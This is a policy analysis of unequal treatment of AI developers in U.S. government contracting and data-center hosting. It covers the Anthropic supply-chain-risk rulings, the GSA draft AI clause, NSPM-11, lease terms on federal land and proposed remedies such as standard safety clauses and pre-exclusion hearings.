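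Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the statute as aimed at subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the ruling turns a defense against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers.

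The two courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had. Lin found that the company's two limits were only contractual and that it couldn't enforce them once the Pentagon was running the model. The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't stay on an old version forever. Both points can be true, since a supplier may be unable to switch off a model already in use and still have a great deal of influence over later versions.

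The two rulings are compatible because section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly than FASCSA does. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But Lin struck down the order against contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic and set aside decisions by eight other agencies to stop using the company's products.

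On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

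### Equal terms and unequal punishment

The Anthropic case does not fit the argument neatly, because Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier. Anthropic lost its contracts by refusing a term that its rivals also faced. A rule requiring equal terms would not have saved those contracts and might have strengthened the Pentagon's position.

The government's later treatment of Anthropic is stronger evidence of inequality. A company that fails to agree on terms normally loses only the sale, but the government also gave Anthropic a label meant for security threats. Anthropic's lawyers presented evidence that the label could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, officials might be able to apply the same label to any supplier that can enforce limits on its product. OpenAI could receive it because of its safety stack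 if a future secretary disliked what the stack blocked. Which companies officials punish would then depend mostly on political favor.

A developer's standing can also differ between agencies in one administration. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and that the administration was not entirely aligned on the company. A developer could be on good terms with Commerce, which tests its models through CAISI, but on bad terms with the Army or the Energy Department, which lease out the land.

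### The GSA clause and NSPM-11

The General Services Administration's draft AI clause would extend much of the Pentagon's position to civilian purchases. It would bar a supplier's AI system from refusing lawful government requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies, but it wouldn't require the supplier to retrain its model. The clause would also override any conflicting terms in the supplier's commercial agreements. GSA took comments on this draft until March 20, 2026, and a final version could differ.

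*The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026) shows how the draft clause, though standard, could burden companies unequally. For example, a small firm selling a document-analysis tool built on Claude would be responsible for Anthropic's compliance, even though it may have only a standard commercial agreement with Anthropic and no way to inspect the models. If a required certification were false, the small firm would also be the easiest target for a lawsuit.

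Uniform duties also cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. If compliance cost every supplier $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05% for one earning $20 billion.

Suppliers would not all end up with the same text. Agencies could revise some parts of the clause for individual orders, including the rules on data and intellectual property, but not the requirement to use American AI, the rules on ideological bias or the government's testing rights. Tillipman expects most agencies to use the standard wording, and large companies with dedicated government divisions to absorb the fixed terms or negotiate around them.

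The testing rights could also lead to unequal treatment. The government could run automated assessments of a supplier's system without disclosing its data or methods. Two suppliers with the same clause could then unknowingly face tests of different difficulty.

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on national security, adds a sanction by instructing agencies to end contracts with firms that act against its AI policies. A policy can be much vaguer than a contract specification, so officials have more room to overlook one company's conduct and punish another's than they do when ending a contract over poor software.

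### The same problems with a landlord

Much of this could happen again if the government were the landlord. Officials would still negotiate with individual companies, often in private, and would usually have another bidder. They would also keep security powers that courts hesitate to question. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision in April, it described Anthropic's losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A data center builder asking a court to stop its removal from a military base might get the same answer.

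The Energy Department's Oak Ridge terms already give officials a comparable power to bar a company as an "unmanageable threat". The terms were written to address foreign influence, but a broad reading of "threat" could cover an American developer, much as FASCSA did. Lin set aside decisions by eight agencies, including the Energy Department, to stop using Anthropic's products. Those decisions concerned software, not land, but a department that won't use a developer's models might not want to host their training either.

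Hosting terms can work much like Hegseth's order to contractors. A landlord can tell its lessee to keep a particular developer off the site, and the developer then loses access because of a contract it never signed. The admission rule suggested earlier, which would admit only developers with a testing agreement, works the same way. The rule is much easier to defend if officials publish the conditions in advance and any developer can meet them.

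FASCSA, however, is a purchasing law about risks to government systems, so it probably doesn't apply to an ordinary tenant that supplies nothing to the government. This is less certain at Fort Bliss and Dugway, where the Army plans to take its rent in computing, which would make the lessees suppliers too. A tenant also has less freedom to leave than Anthropic had, because it can't move its buildings to another landlord. Anthropic could keep selling Claude to other customers after losing the Pentagon's business.

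### Developers on private land

Hosting terms create a second inequality because they don't bind developers that train their models on private land. Most American AI computing will probably stay on private land for years, so the government may test one company's model while a rival releases an equally capable model untested.

A hosted developer has no strong complaint about unequal terms if it knew the duty when it signed. In the earlier illustrative example, the hosted developer had to pay for testing but still came out ahead, because its site opened six months sooner than that of its rival on private land, which had no such duty. The hosted developer agreed to the duty, like the rent, in exchange for a better site.

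This reply depends on the company getting a benefit for what it pays. Companies that lease military land must pay market value. If an appraiser values the land without the safety duties, the company pays the full price of an unrestricted site plus the cost of the duties. The benefit would then have to come from faster permits, available power or better security. If the appraisal takes the duties into account, the rent should be lower, and taxpayers bear part of the cost.

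If the government adds a safety duty after the tenant has built, the duty can't be defended as something the tenant gives in exchange for the site, because the tenant can no longer compare the site with its alternatives. Its acceptance is then little evidence that the bargain was fair. That defense is also weaker if the duty covers models that have nothing to do with the site, or if the government has made private sites hard to use and then offers its own land instead.

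Private developers could make the opposite complaint. A hosted company may get faster permits and a secure site, and may sell more easily to agencies that prefer models the government has already tested. A rival that couldn't get a site might reasonably call this a subsidy. Which company has the better deal depends on the numbers in each case, which outsiders rarely know.

A model trained at a private site can be just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack as one trained on government compute. Paying the hosted developer a fair price for submitting to tests does not reduce that risk. Only a duty that also covers private sites would, and creating one takes a statute or agreements with the other developers.

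### Whether unequal duties make people less safe

The argument's final step, from unequal terms to reduced safety, is the weakest. If a government hosts two of five leading developers and tests only their models, it treats the firms unequally, but it should still catch more dangers than if it tested none. A critic who claims that safety suffers has to show that the inequality causes some further harm.

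Unequal terms could push risky work out of government hosting. A hosted developer that must wait 30 days before each release may move its most capable models to a private campus, leaving the government to test the less important ones. This is a good reason to keep delays short, but a weak objection to a duty to protect model weights, which doesn't slow releases.

A more serious harm could come from developers competing for official approval. OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want" (Tillipman). If officials reward the most obliging company, developers have a reason to abandon limits they think are necessary. The Anthropic case suggests that a developer can lose a lot by refusing.

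The direction of this pressure depends on what officials want. A government that gave its best sites to developers with strong security and good testing records would encourage the others to improve. But the next administration would have the same freedom and might prefer developers that promised fewer restrictions on military use. Companies planning a campus that will operate for 20 years have to consider both possibilities.

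### When different treatment is justified

Some differences between leases make sense. A developer that tests models' hacking skills at a site needs isolated networks and rules for reporting an escape. A company that only uses the site to serve finished models to customers may need neither. Giving both the same lease would either hold the second company to requirements it doesn't need or leave the first with too few safeguards. A 100-megawatt site may also need less protection than a multi-gigawatt campus that holds a leading developer's newest weights.

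Statutes, like hosting terms, don't treat all companies equally. Under California's revenue test, for example, a company earning $490 million can avoid duties that apply to one earning $510 million, even if their models are equally dangerous.

A company can read a statutory threshold, work out which side it is on and challenge an official who misapplies it, but it may never learn why a competitor's lease has lighter terms. A government landlord can justify a difference by giving a reason that would apply to any other company in the same position, such as that the tenant runs cyberattack tests. A tenant's criticism of the secretary or the skill of its lawyers would not justify one.

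### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to publish a standard set of safety clauses with each solicitation. The Army came close to this with its sample lease, but it later negotiated exclusively with the winners, and standard terms can loosen once only one bidder is left. An agency could guard against this by publishing every change to the safety clauses, with reasons, before it signs. The agency could reopen the competition if a change would have attracted other bidders.

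The clauses should also put each duty on a company that can carry it out. Making a small lessee answer for a large developer's testing would repeat the problem in the GSA draft. Applying identical clauses to every federal site makes a lease look more like regulation, which raises the legal risk discussed earlier. An agency can lower that risk by recording why each site needs the clauses.

Companies might prefer an equal-terms guarantee, a promise that if the government gives a later tenant a better deal, earlier tenants get it too. Suppose four tenants each accept a 30-day testing period and a fifth bargains it down to 10 days. The guarantee would cut the period to 10 days for all five, so every model at the other four sites would lose 20 days of testing. Officials might therefore refuse the concession, because it would shorten testing at five sites instead of one. But if the fifth tenant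 were powerful enough to get it anyway, the guarantee would leave all five sites with less testing.

Hosting terms would work better if they treated safety duties differently from other terms. The government could promise every company equal access to appeals, equal protection for trade secrets and equally fast tests, while setting a fixed minimum for the tests themselves. This would protect companies against favoritism, and no concession to one company could lower the minimum.

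Competitive solicitation gives several companies a chance at the site and can settle the safety duties before anyone knows who will win. Bidders would then compete on price, speed and financing, and could offer safety measures beyond the required minimum. The benefit is small if only one serious bidder applies, and it disappears if officials leave the safety terms to later negotiations.

Executive Order 14141 paired a competition review of each selection with support for bids by small firms. Both are useful, but neither controls what happens after selection. A review at selection can't cover a waiver that the largest tenant receives five years later, so an agency should repeat the review whenever it changes a safety duty. Help with a bid also does little about the cost of a site. A small developer would need partners or a much smaller plot, and might benefit more from a right to rent computing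 at another company's campus.

The Anthropic case suggests that officials should also hold a hearing before they exclude a company. Hegseth made the Pentagon's formal decision on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19 and rejected the company's objections on June 3. That month, according to MeriTalk, Michael said the Pentagon had already completed about two-thirds of its move to other AI suppliers. A later win in court could remove the label, but it couldn't restore Anthropic's place in the systems that had already switched.

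A tenant could lose even more from such a delay. A lease could let officials suspend a developer's access immediately in an emergency, but only for a short fixed period, and then require a hearing before someone outside the leasing office. The Oak Ridge terms instead make the department's decisions on foreign influence "not appealable".

Rival companies are the most likely to notice favoritism, so they need a way to object to it. A losing bidder can formally protest a federal purchase, but its right to protest a lease of government land is less certain. Congress could give bidders that right for data center leases, and let existing tenants protest when a competitor receives an unexplained waiver.
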